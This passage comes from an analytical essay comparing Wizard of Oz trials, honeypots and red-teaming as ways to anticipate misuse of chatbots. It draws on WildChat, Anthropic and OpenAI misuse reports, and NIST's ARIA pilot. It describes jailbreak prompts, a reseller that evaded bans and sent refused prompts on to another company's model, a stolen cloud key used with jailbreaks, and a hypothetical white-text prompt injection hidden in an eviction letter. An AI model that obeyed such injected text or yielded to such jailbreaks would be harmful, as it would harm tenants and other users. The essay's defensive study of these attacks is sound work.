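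At present, the companies that run such trials are best placed to compare recruits with real users, because they hold both the trial transcripts and the logs of the released product. Public logs are a poor replacement. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), WildChat contains conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that users agreed to share, and the LMSYS conversations come from a demonstration site and a site for comparing chatbots. These users were pursuing their own purposes, but they may not resemble the customers of a particular product. Recruits today would also have had years more practice with chatbots than WildChat's users had. A university could avoid both problems by running a trial of a small service, such as a library assistant, then releasing it and studying the logs.

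## Can a trial reveal misuse?

A Wizard of Oz trial can predict what users will ask only if its participants want the same things as later users, and a match is least likely for users who mean harm. Someone planning to defraud pensioners has little reason to join a study, and anyone who did would probably ask about something else while researchers were reading. To judge how much a trial would miss, a developer needs to know what people who misuse released systems ask for, and how often.

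### What released systems receive

Some of the best public evidence is in *WildChat*. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built this dataset by offering the public free chatbots running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to the collection of their conversations and then confirm that the researchers could publish them. The conversations came from 204,736 internet addresses, which the researchers treat as an estimate of the number of users.

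The researchers ran two automatic toxicity filters on users' messages. OpenAI's filter flagged 6.05 per cent of them, and Detoxify flagged 8.12 per cent. At least one filter flagged 10.46 per cent, but both flagged only 3.73 per cent. The researchers checked messages that only one filter had flagged and found that most were toxic, so the true rate is probably closer to 10.46 per cent than to 3.73 per cent.

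Toxicity is a poor measure of misuse, however. Sexual content made up 88.5 per cent of the user messages that OpenAI's filter flagged, and some of it may have been for novels. The filter's other categories were harassment, hate, violence and self-harm, while Detoxify's included insults, obscenity and threats. Neither had a category for fraud or malicious software, so a polite request for a convincing fake email from a bank would have passed both.

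Zhao and colleagues also ran OpenAI's filter on other collections. It flagged 3.08 per cent of user messages in a sample from LMSYS, where people were also using chatbots for their own purposes. It flagged 0.53 per cent in Open Assistant, where volunteers wrote prompts to help train a model, and almost nothing in Dolly, where experts wrote the prompts. These collections differ in many ways, and their makers may have removed offensive entries, so the gap doesn't measure how much contributors restrained themselves. But participants in a trial have more in common with Open Assistant's contributors than with WildChat's users, so a developer should expect the filter to flag similarly few of their messages.

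WildChat's users knew that strangers might read their conversations, and many still wrote things that the filters flagged. Being recorded evidently doesn't stop people if they are anonymous and came for their own reasons. Zhao and colleagues expect that many users worked in information technology, because the service was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and that others came from Reddit forums where people had posted the link. They also warn that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted toxic conversations. Requests for sexual content may therefore be more common in WildChat than in a product with named accounts. Requests for help with crime are probably less common, since few people planning a crime would agree to have their conversations published.

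Developers' records of banned users have almost the opposite bias. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic counted 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account. Two-thirds of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, for example by developing malware. Anthropic selected these accounts from a larger number of banned ones because it had enough detail about them to assess the attackers' techniques.

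This is good evidence about the kinds of cyber misuse that Anthropic can recognise, but we can't calculate prevalence from it without the total number of accounts and an estimate of how many attackers went unnoticed. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, or Anthropic may have become better at catching the dangerous ones.

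### How many people a trial needs

If users asked for a certain kind of harmful help in one prompt in a thousand, and prompts were independent, a trial with 400 prompts would have a 33 per cent chance of including at least one such request. A trial would need about 3,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance.

A few people often account for much of a given kind of misuse, so prompts aren't independent. Jailbreak prompts are texts meant to trick a model into producing what its developer has forbidden. Zhao and colleagues counted the seven most prominent ones in WildChat, many of which were exact copies of texts circulating online. The most common, "Narotica", asks for explicit stories. It appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 addresses, or about one user in a thousand, who sent it an average of 18 times each. At most 0.6 per cent of all users sent any of the seven.

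A more realistic calculation therefore has to count people as well as prompts. Let m be the number of participants and k the number of prompts each of them sends. Let q be the share of people who would misuse the system, and r the chance that any one of their prompts is of the harmful kind. The chance that the trial records at least one harmful prompt is

P = 1 − [1 − q(1 − (1 − r)ᵏ)]ᵐ.

The expression 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ is the chance that a person who would misuse the system does so at least once in k prompts. If q is 1 per cent and r is 10 per cent, one prompt in a thousand is harmful overall, as before, but it now matters a great deal who sends the prompts:

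| Participants | Prompts each | Total prompts | Chance of at least one harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 23% |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 33% |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 93% |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 98% |

Making the 40 participants write ten times as much raises the chance of seeing misuse by only ten percentage points, because in two trials out of three none of the participants would misuse the system. To have a 95 per cent chance of including someone who would, a developer needs 299 participants.

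Even that assumes participants behave as they would in private. If nine in ten of those who would misuse the system hold back during the trial, 299 participants give only a 26 per cent chance of seeing any misuse, and a 95 per cent chance would require about 3,000 participants. Few trials with human wizards could be that large.

By the same arithmetic, a developer who sees no misuse in a trial with 40 participants can't confidently rule out that 7 per cent of users will misuse the product. If 7 per cent of people would misuse the system and none of them held back during the trial, about one such trial in twenty would still record no misuse.

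The developer could improve the odds of seeing misuse by recruiting from forums where people trade jailbreaks. This would raise q and might reveal new kinds of misuse, but the trial would no longer measure how common misuse is. It would also be close to red-teaming, particularly if the developer encouraged participants to misuse the system as badly as they could.

### What participants hide and what they let slip

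Most people who mean harm will act like everyone else in a trial, so the researchers will be unable to identify them. A participant has usually given the researchers a name and signed a consent form, and often expects payment. Participants who ask for help with a crime could forfeit the payment or be reported to the police. They would also gain little by asking, because they are using an untested system for an hour and could ask a released one from home.

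Insults differ from other misuse because people rarely plan them. A participant may swear at a bot because it said something stupid. Participants in Labat's customer-service study got angry at the bots even though the researchers knew who the participants were, so a trial can record this kind of abuse.

People also like to test a system's limits. The programmer who asked Apiza about the weather may have been doing this. It carries little risk, since anyone can say afterwards that they were joking, and some participants may think it's what the researchers want. Testing limits seems to be more common in public, judging by the many adversarial conversations with BlenderBot 3. Some of those users were probably just curious, and a trial has a fair chance of including people like them. A trial can therefore show a developer how an ordinary person first tries to get round a refusal, but it is unlikely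 to include anyone who would keep trying for a week.

Trials probably miss sexual requests more than any other kind of forbidden request. They were the most common type of flagged message in WildChat, but few people would type one in a university laboratory, because it would be embarrassing. Most of these requests endanger nobody, but a developer who relied on a trial could underestimate how common they are.

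Distress is easier to observe than criminal intent, because a distressed person may want help and has less reason to hide. Participants who believe they are talking to a computer may even be more willing to disclose distress, because people seem to fear judgment less from a machine. In WildChat, OpenAI's filter flagged one in 2,000 user messages for self-harm. Most small trials won't receive such a message, but experimenters can't rule it out.

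### When a participant asks for harm or reveals danger

Before the first session, the experimenters should decide what the wizard will do if someone asks for something harmful. He can send the refusal planned for the product and let the conversation continue. He shouldn't provide information that would help someone cause harm, even if the finished product might fail to refuse. The trial is meant to show what people ask, and the developer can find out later how the model would answer.

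The wizard also shouldn't coax participants to go further. If he replies to a joke about poisoning a neighbour by asking which neighbour, he may prolong the conversation about poison. Counting a conversation he helped to cause would inflate the estimate of misuse and be unfair to the participant, who believes she is joking with a machine.

A disclosure of danger calls for a different response. For example, a woman trying out a household assistant might type "he says he'll kill me if I leave". She thinks only a machine has received this, but a person has read it and may be able to help. The wizard should stop pretending, tell her that a human is there, and bring in someone with the right training. That person should be on call from the start and have the local emergency numbers. Stepping in makes the session unusable as data, and the researchers should accept that before they begin.

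Labat's wizards received an hour of training, which may be enough for a trial about lost luggage, but a trial about health, relationships or money needs better preparation. If an LLM plays the wizard in thousands of conversations, nobody may be reading when a participant mentions suicide at night. Such a trial needs automatic alerts and someone on duty to receive them whenever it is running.

The experimenters must also decide, with their ethics committee and probably a lawyer, when they would break confidentiality. Participants have a right to know this before they agree to take part. But explaining in the consent form when researchers will contact the police also warns anyone with something to hide, so a trial that is honest about this will record less misuse than a dishonest one might.

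### Two forecasts and their outcomes

Microsoft's chatbot Tay shows how pre-release expectations of misuse can fail. Microsoft released Tay, which was aimed at young Americans, on Twitter in March 2016. Within 24 hours, a coordinated attack by some users had led it to post offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee of Microsoft wrote that the company had added filters, carried out extensive user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. He said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack.

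More user studies of the same kind might not have helped. The attackers worked together and had a Twitter audience that rewarded them for every shocking post, while a person testing a chatbot alone has no accomplices or audience. To reproduce those conditions, Microsoft would have had to invite a crowd of strangers and let them see each other's results, which is nearly the same as releasing the bot. This account comes from Microsoft, though, and a company may prefer to blame an attack rather than a design that an ordinary tester could have broken.

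OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compares expected and actual misuse over a longer period. OpenAI had designed its rules and detection around risks suggested by its own and outside research, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its code-writing model. After release, it stopped hundreds of people or groups who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

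OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and it had underestimated how common the rest would be. These two mistakes need different corrections, because a developer who knows about a kind of misuse but thinks it is rare may already have a safeguard that needs only more staff or computing power.

The wrong forecast also led to a weak safeguard. Because earlier propaganda campaigns had employed people to write long misleading articles, OpenAI limited the length of the text that GPT-3 could produce. It later ran a pilot of long-form writing with a few customers and found that such limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be the greater risk.

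A Wizard of Oz trial would probably have missed the medical spam, since people who sell fake cures don't need to practise on a research prototype. It might have given an early sign of the role-play if participants could choose their own topics, because even harmless stories would have shown that people like to act out scenes with a language model. A developer could then have asked what the unpleasant versions would look like. OpenAI first released GPT-3 as a private beta, to a small group of users who had their own purposes. A private beta gives better evidence about motive than a trial does, but a developer who has to approve each user will still miss most of the people it would have turned away.

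### What developers see now

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from scams and surveillance to weapons development. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, so they help with planning against severe misuse but not with estimating how common it is.

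Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* reports that Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller serving dozens of life scientists in a country where the company doesn't offer its models. The reseller disguised its customers' locations, hid the content of their messages, and automatically sent any prompt that Claude refused to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days under new identities, and within weeks Claude was helping to edit reports of the same research.

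Anthropic could not find out what the research was for. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said in The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* that nobody announces a plan to build a biological weapon, and called the situation "incredibly nuanced".

A trial probably could not have revealed this. A scientist asking for help with a grant application looks like an ideal participant, and a wizard without training in virology might have corrected the grammar and sent it back without recognizing a problem. The disguised location, the new identities and the switch to another company's model were all outside the conversation, so a trial transcript would not have shown them.

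Some misuse consists of sending a very large number of prompts. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic*, Anthropic recorded more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 from over 3,500 accounts that it classed as fraudulent, or about 43,000 per account. The account owners were collecting Claude's answers to train competing models. Any one of these prompts might look like a normal question, so a trial could contain dozens like it without giving a developer reason to worry.

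People who misuse a system also learn from being caught, so a trial before release can at best record their first attempts. IT Brew (2025) describes an OpenAI report in which some of them had begun deleting the long dashes from their generated text so that readers wouldn't recognise it as AI writing.

### Plausibility, performance and observed use

In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) divide the study of malicious use into three stages, which helps to show where a trial could contribute. At the plausibility stage, researchers ask whether a system can be used for a certain harmful purpose. At the performance stage, they ask how well it serves that purpose, including whether it is cheaper, easier or more reliable than the alternatives. At the observed use stage, they study what people do with it.

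A trial with a human wizard can't help assess plausibility or performance, because both depend on the model's abilities. A trial with a working prototype could help assess performance by showing how easily ordinary people get useful answers. But Goldstein and Sastry point out that researchers have a duty to minimise harm to participants. The most informative experiment would give the system to real propagandists or terrorists and watch what they did with it, which would clearly be unethical.

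For observed use, Goldstein and Sastry want to know what the misuse is, who is responsible, and how often it happens. A trial might suggest what the misuse will be, but researchers can learn little from it about who will misuse the product or how often, because people who would do so mostly stay away from trials. Records of released systems have a similar weakness, since the misuse that companies miss may differ from the misuse they find, but those records at least include people who came with harmful aims of their own.

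A trial may be most useful before any of the three stages begins, when researchers list the harmful uses they will investigate. Goldstein and Sastry suggest several ways of drawing up this list, including asking experts and studying past incidents. They stress that their framework can't reduce uncertainty about a use that nobody has thought of. Analysts tend to assume that adversaries will behave as the analysts would. In the 1980s, for example, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would use public encryption code to break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities.

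A trial can reveal possible misuse even if no participant means harm. Participants are usually not security analysts, so they may make requests that the experimenters did not expect. Suppose a participant asks a travel assistant when her sister's flight lands. An experimenter might realise that a stalker could ask the same question, and add tracking other people's journeys to a list of possible misuses. Red-teamers could then test what the model reveals.

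### Decoys for people who mean harm

The nearest thing to a Wizard of Oz trial for hostile users is a honeypot, a decoy that looks like a real system carelessly left open and records what intruders do. Intruders haven't consented to being studied and don't know that anyone is watching, so they have less reason to behave well than trial participants do. Like those participants, they will act naturally only if they believe the system is real.

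For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) built a decoy that imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers, but had no model behind it. A simple version always gave the same reply to a prompt, while a more elaborate one recognised common prompts, repeated words on request and did basic arithmetic. The researchers added delays based on measurements of the real software, including almost a minute when a visitor asked for a model that wasn't already loaded.

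Over 84 days in the summer of 2026, four copies of the decoy received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. Almost four-fifths of the requests were only for information such as which models were available. About 56,000 were prompts for a model, and more than half of these were arithmetic questions, such as seven times eight. Other visitors asked the model to repeat a number or say which model it was. Only 19 prompts, or about one in 3,000, were for plainly harmful content such as instructions for making illegal drugs.

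The visitors did or attempted more harm through the software around the supposed model. Some looked for passwords and access keys. Others tried to install cryptocurrency miners or to create a model that would beg its users for bitcoin. A developer thinking only about harmful conversations would have missed most of this, and a Wizard of Oz trial in which participants can only type into a chat window would not have revealed it.

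The one-in-3,000 figure isn't a good estimate of what intruders would ask a working model. Elzer and colleagues think the trivial questions were probably meant to check that a model was there and find out what it could do. In 144 requests, for example, visitors asked the decoy to remember a word and then repeat it. A visitor who gets a stock answer to such a test has no reason to continue. Much of the traffic was also automated, so the decoy mostly recorded how programs search for open systems, and much less about what the programs' owners would do after finding one.

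A decoy with a real model behind it had a very different result. The security company Permiso had been investigating thefts of access to AI models on Amazon's cloud service, but none of the victims had fully logged the prompts (Krebs on Security, 2024). Permiso therefore left out an access key as bait, and somebody began using it within minutes. The attacker made more than 75,000 successful calls to the model in two days, according to Permiso's findings, quoted in Slashdot's *A Single Cloud Compromise Can Feed an Army of AI Sex Bots*. Almost all were for sexual role-play, and some involved child sexual abuse. Permiso's *When AI Gets Hijacked* concludes that the attacker was running a chat service for other people and using common jailbreaks to get past the model's filters.

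The contrast is consistent with intruders saving their real requests for a system that works, but it doesn't prove this, because a stolen cloud key and an open Ollama server attract different people. The 75,000 calls also came through a single service, so they are weak evidence about what intruders in general want. But they may be unusually good evidence about that service's customers, who presumably didn't know that a security company was recording their conversations.

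Permiso's decoy was realistic because it ran on a working model, but for two days that model produced the kind of content that its safeguards were supposed to prevent. Elzer's decoy could not do this harm because it had no such content to give. Elzer and colleagues suggest that a later version could use a small language model, which might pass more of the visitors' tests. The researchers would then have to keep visitors interested without giving them real help, as a wizard must when a request is harmful.

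Even a perfect decoy would attract only people who look for systems to break into. The scientists who wanted help with their grant application already had a reseller, so they would have had no reason to search for an unprotected server.

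## How the findings compare with red-teaming

A developer who can't recruit people with harmful aims for a trial can pay others to act as if they had such aims. This is the idea behind red-teaming. Its results are very different from a trial's because the participants are told to attack the system.

In a pilot study of chatbots, NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, asked some people to plan a meal that suited their own diet and others to red-team the chatbot by getting it to suggest ingredients that a user had ruled out. A person planning her own dinner might mention a peanut allergy and ask what to do with half a cabbage. A red-teamer might mention the allergy, change the subject for several messages and then ask for a satay recipe. The developer learns from the cabbage question what people want from a meal planner. If the chatbot gives the red-teamer a recipe with peanuts,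 the developer learns that it can lose track of an allergy, but not how often users will have conversations like that one.

Red-teamers need the real model, because their findings are about what it does. Those findings apply to one version and may be out of date once the developer trains the next. A Wizard of Oz trial provides no evidence about the model's replies, but a developer can run one before the model exists.

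### Thirty-nine thousand attacks

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a large early exercise at Anthropic. The researchers recruited 324 people in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to attack the company's language models, and released 38,961 attacks. The models are long out of date, but the attacks still show what people do when someone pays them to make a chatbot misbehave.

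The researchers told workers to make the AI "behave badly". They suggested a few topics but let workers choose their own. They also asked workers to be creative and to keep each attack to one topic. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

Workers reported success in about 35 per cent of attacks. That rate doesn't predict how often users will receive a harmful reply. Most users aren't trying to get one, and those who try usually see one reply at a time. If each reply independently had a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, a worker who saw two would have a 36 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. People also disagreed about what counted as success. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the attacks, Fleiss' kappa for agreement among them and the original attacker was only 0.32.

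About 50 workers produced 80 per cent of the attacks, roughly 620 each, compared with fewer than 30 each for everyone else. The researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so workers earned more by being fast than by being original. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a particular group, starting with a particular letter, and varied the group and the letter. The collection is therefore less varied than the number of attacks suggests.

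The reviewers also labelled each of the 1,000 attacks with up to two of twenty topics. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent wrongdoing such as lying and cheating, and bullying. Self-harm, child abuse and terrorism were less common. The reviewers labelled many attacks "Other" because they fitted none of the named topics, which suggests that a developer who gives a red team a fixed list of harms will miss some.

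Misuse by real users seems to involve a different mix of topics. Sexual content made up most of what OpenAI's filter flagged in WildChat, but it was not among the red team's five most common topics. The comparison is rough, because the filter and the reviewers sorted text differently and WildChat's anonymity may have attracted people who wanted such content. Still, the red team's instructions plausibly explain some of the gap, because workers who have to make a chatbot look bad will think of slurs rather than the erotic stories that some users want for themselves.

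The crowd also missed attacks that worked. Anthropic's own staff found that they could get harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the released collection contained no attacks of this type. Nobody in the crowd asked for malicious code either, although the models were trained on some code. A Wizard of Oz trial might have given an early sign of the role-play, as it might have with GPT-3, but probably not of requests for malicious code.

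The workers' expertise limited what the exercise could establish about the severity of harmful replies. Some workers asked for instructions for building a bomb or making methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that the workers could tell whether the answers would work. A non-expert could mistake useless instructions for dangerous ones or overlook a detail that a chemist needed.

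The exercise was better suited to comparing models. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and didn't tell them which they were attacking. An automatic score of how harmful the replies were showed that models trained on people's preferences between replies became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types of model did not. These results held when the researchers accounted for the few very active workers and for differences in skill, so a crowd can be useful for comparing two safeguards even if it is a poor guide to the range of possible attacks.

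### What "red-teaming" can refer to

The public can also attack models in person, as attendees did at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in 2023. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined that event along with five exercises by companies, including the one at Anthropic. DEF CON's organisers held a single round, limited participants' time, and let them use the models only through an interface for sending prompts. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds working under such limits mostly pursued risks where they could succeed quickly, so harder ones might go untested. For example, an attendee with only a few minutes has good reason to try to get an insult from a model before trying to get a working computer virus.

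Their wider criticism is that organisations use the word "red-teaming" for very different activities. In the six cases, some organisers looked for anything harmful, while others investigated a specific risk such as a threat to national security. Some ran one round, and others used early results to decide what to attack next. The attackers were selected experts, crowds or other language models. Experts usually had more time and sometimes had access to a model without its safeguards. Organisers published examples of harmful replies in only three of the six cases, and the full set of attacks in only one.

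Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater". A regulator who hears only that a company red-teamed its model can't tell whether ten virologists tested it for a month or a crowd tested it for an afternoon. The paper therefore proposes questions for organisers to answer about each exercise, such as which version they tested, what threat they had in mind, who took part, and who will see the results.

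Part of this criticism can be answered well. If a red team gets a model to reveal a patient's address, the model has that fault, no matter how haphazard the search was. Varying the aims and teams can also make sense, because a virologist and a crowd will find different things. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private. Their criticism is much harder to answer when a red team finds nothing, since the reason could be a safe model, a hurried team or the wrong experts. It also applies to comparisons between the results of two exercises.

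In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) propose opening red-teaming to the public as a practical remedy for some of these faults. They say that most people able to do expert red-teaming at scale work for AI laboratories. In-house teams may lack diversity and tend to look for kinds of harm that developers have already named. An online exercise in autumn 2024 was open to any adult living in the United States, and 457 people enrolled. A separate exercise, organised with the Singapore government, tested for bias in nine countries and languages.

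Broad recruitment should help with local knowledge, since a developer in California may not recognise an insult in Malay. But Kennedy and colleagues do not report how many failures the public found that in-house teams had missed. The organisers chose the thirty highest scorers from the online exercise for a later exercise at a conference, which is a good way to find skilled attackers but makes the team less like the public. Even members of the public do not behave as ordinary users when an organiser has told them to attack the system.

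The conference exercise also illustrates the uneven reporting that Feffer and colleagues criticize. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says participants found 139 new ways to break AI systems, but that the results remained unpublished, reportedly for political reasons, so other developers could not check their own systems for the same faults.

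Many red teams are much smaller. NORC, a US research organisation, describes a test of an assistant for people who look after older adults. The testers were five NORC staff from outside the project, some of whom pretended to be lay users. They may have known which medical questions were dangerous, but unless they had cared for an older adult themselves, they could only guess what a daughter would type after her father had fallen.

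### Red-teamers and ordinary users on the same systems

NIST's pilot of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme is the closest thing to a direct comparison between red-teaming and a trial. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested the applications with scripted prompts, with red-teamers, and with ordinary users, whom it called field testers.

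*NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) requires software to generate every reply. The field testers therefore had instructions similar to those of participants in a Wizard of Oz trial, but they were talking to software instead of a hidden person.

The pilot had three scenarios, each of which stood in for a more serious risk:

- A TV guide had to discuss a series without revealing what happened after a certain episode. Spoilers stood in for dangerous information, such as how to obtain biological materials.
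- A meal planner had to respect people's diets and allergies. It stood in for systems that serve some groups worse than others.
- A travel planner had to give factual advice. It stood in for systems that state falsehoods with confidence.

NIST told red-teamers to break each application's guardrails, the rules about what it may and may not provide, for example by trying to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. NIST gave field testers an ordinary goal, such as planning a trip to suit their own preferences, and they could continue until they had what they needed. Under the plan, field testers also chose the TV series, while NIST chose it for the red-teamers. Before each scenario, field testers had a "Free Play" session on any topic they liked.

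Seven annotators then assessed 508 conversations from the pilot, using the same categories for all three kinds of testing. NIST combined their judgments with questionnaire answers to give each application a risk score from 0 to 10, with higher scores indicating more risk. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores for three applications, based on 196 conversations and the opinions of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers. NIST's full results include a separate score for guardrail violations.

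| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, scripted prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Overall, red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Overall, field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Guardrail violations, scripted prompts | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Guardrail violations, red-teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Guardrail violations, field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

All three applications scored worse on guardrail violations with red-teamers than with field testers. The gap was large for the TV guide and small for the travel planner. This may be because some failures happen only if someone tries to cause them. A TV guide user who wants to avoid spoilers won't press for the ending, but a travel planner can invent a museum for anyone who asks what to see. With so few testers, though, chance could also explain the pattern.

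The TV guide's overall score was worst with field testers, because they found its answers unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. Red-teamers had little reason to notice this, since they weren't trying to choose something to watch. The TV guide got the lowest possible risk score for revealing spoilers in the field testers' questionnaires, but annotators recorded guardrail violations in field testing. Field testers may not have recognised spoilers for series they hadn't seen. Some of the violations may also have been needless refusals, because NIST counted it as a violation when an application withheld something it was allowed to share.

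The meal planner did worst with the script, a set of requests for ways to make hamburgers and hot dogs for people with different needs, such as a vegetarian and someone with a nut allergy. One request was for them "the more raw, the better". Greenberg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the model may have handled scripted prompts badly, or the script may not have resembled real use. They also warn that the high scores came from small samples.

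The exact numbers are only a rough guide. NIST did not estimate their uncertainty, and it warns against comparing the columns because each application had a different task. Comparing the rows is also risky, because red-teamers and field testers answered different questionnaires, and NIST combined the field-testing results using medians but the red-teaming results using means. If ten of the 19 field testers had no trouble and nine met serious failures, the median would be the same as if all 19 had had no trouble.

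The rate of violations also depended on how NIST judged them. In the calibrated judgments, annotators found a violation in 49 of 267 cases, or 18 per cent. Among the definite answers in the uncalibrated judgments, they found one in 185 of 630, or 29 per cent. These counts combine all three kinds of testing, so they don't show how many violations the red-teamers caused.

ARIA's pilot allows safe testing by replacing serious risks with harmless stand-ins, such as revealing how a sitcom ends. This also removes much of what keeps people with harmful aims out of trials, including the fear of arrest. The pilot can therefore help show how well a guardrail resists people who want to get round it, but not whether people who want dangerous information would ask for it while researchers were watching.

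NIST's annotators judged whether the applications' answers were risky, useful and relevant, and how the conversations went. They did not categorize the users' prompts. The pilot's results therefore show how the applications performed under each kind of testing, but not how many kinds of request the field testers made that the red-teamers did not.

### The two methods side by side

| | Wizard of Oz trial | Red-teaming |
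|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prompts | Recruited participants | Experts, crowds or language models |
| Motive | To complete a task, assigned or their own | To make the system fail |
| System needed | None, if a wizard can imitate it | A working model or prototype |
| Coverage | Better for ordinary requests and misunderstandings | Better for deliberate attacks |
| Prevalence | A rough estimate for common requests, if the participants and tasks are realistic | No estimate, because people attack on instruction |
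| Severity | Little evidence, because the wizard writes the replies | Good evidence about failures that the team can produce and judge |
| Typical blind spot | People who stay away or hold back | Ordinary requests that go wrong, and attacks nobody on the team thinks of |

Neither method alone can tell a developer how often a released system will give a harmful reply. The share of conversations in which that happens is

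H = a × s + (1 − a) × f,

where a is the share of conversations in which the user attacks the system, s is the share of those attacks that succeed, and f is the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong. Red-teaming provides evidence about s, though real attackers may be more or less skilled than the team. Field testing with a working system provides evidence about f. A Wizard of Oz trial can provide weak evidence about a, which is probably too low because people hide their intentions, and none about s or f.

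Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is an attack, that 35 per cent of attacks produce a harmful reply, and that one ordinary conversation in a thousand does too. In 100,000 conversations, attackers will get 35 harmful replies and ordinary users about 100. A developer who relied only on red-teaming would overlook the ordinary users' 100. The attackers' 35 may still do more harm in total, so the developer also needs to know how severe each kind of failure is.

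### An invented example: a housing charity's chatbot

In a hypothetical example, a housing charity plans a chatbot to advise tenants. The chatbot will read letters that people upload and have access to the charity's case notes. The charity asks people in its waiting room to try the chatbot with their own problems, while an experienced adviser secretly writes the replies. Later, the charity gives a prototype to a red team that includes a housing lawyer and a security specialist.

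The trial would probably turn up prompts like these, which the red team would miss:

- "hes put all my stuff in the hallway and my daughters inhaler is in there"
- "can you ring the council and tell them im not lying"
- "if i complain about the mould do i lose the flat. dont write this down"

None of these messages is an attack, so a red-teamer has no reason to write them. A lawyer pretending to be a tenant would probably ask a clear question about unlawful eviction. The woman in the first message doesn't ask a question, and the chatbot has to recognise that a child may need medicine now. The second person thinks the chatbot can make telephone calls. The third wants the conversation kept secret, which the charity may not be able to promise because it stores conversations.

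The red team would probably find three other prompts, which the trial would miss:

- A man who says he is a landlord asks how to word a text message so that his tenant will leave without a court order.
- Someone uploads an eviction letter containing a line in white text, which tells any AI system reading it to say that the tenant has no right to object.
- A woman says she is helping her sister and asks which refuge the charity found for her.

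The charity recruited participants in its own waiting room, so the trial is unlikely to include a landlord, who might hide instructions in an eviction letter when a tenant wouldn't. It is also unlikely to include a violent former partner looking for the refuge. Red-teamers can try the attacks these people might make and check whether each one works. If the prototype names the refuge once in twenty attempts, the charity should remove the prototype's access to the case notes, even if almost nobody will ever ask about the refuge.

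In practice, the findings would overlap somewhat. A red-teamer who had once faced eviction might think of the inhaler, and a tenant might mention her sister's refuge. The charity could give the trial's transcripts to the red team. Once the red-teamers know that tenants ask the chatbot to keep secrets, they can test whether it falsely promises to.

### The missing head-to-head test

No published study seems to run a Wizard of Oz trial and a red-team exercise on the same product and compare the prompts. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, describes how to use field testing and red-teaming together, but on AI systems already in use rather than ones simulated by a person.

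Researchers could separate the effect of the instructions from differences between the people by recruiting one pool of participants and assigning them at random to three groups. The first group would bring their own problems to a prototype, and the second would try to make the same prototype fail. The third would bring their own problems to a wizard, and comparing their prompts with the first group's would show how much the wizard changed what people asked. An expert red team would be a separate comparison, since its members would differ from the others in skill as well as instructions.

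The researchers could then sort all the prompts blind and compare them with users' prompts after release, as in the proposed study of recruits and real users. Suppose users sent eighty kinds of prompt. If the trial had found sixty of these and the red team twenty, with eight found by both, the trial would have covered 75 per cent, the red team 25 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The red team would have added only twelve kinds, but if one of them was the request for the refuge's name, that would have easily justified the red-teaming.

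The researchers should also keep a list of the red team's attacks that no user has tried yet. These would not count towards coverage, but a user could still try a severe one in the product's second year.

An easier first step would be to sort the prompts that NIST has already collected. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) say in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that NIST plans to publish anonymised conversations after each series of tests. Anyone could then count how many kinds of request came only from the field testers and how many came only from the red-teamers.

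## Simulated users and replayed conversations

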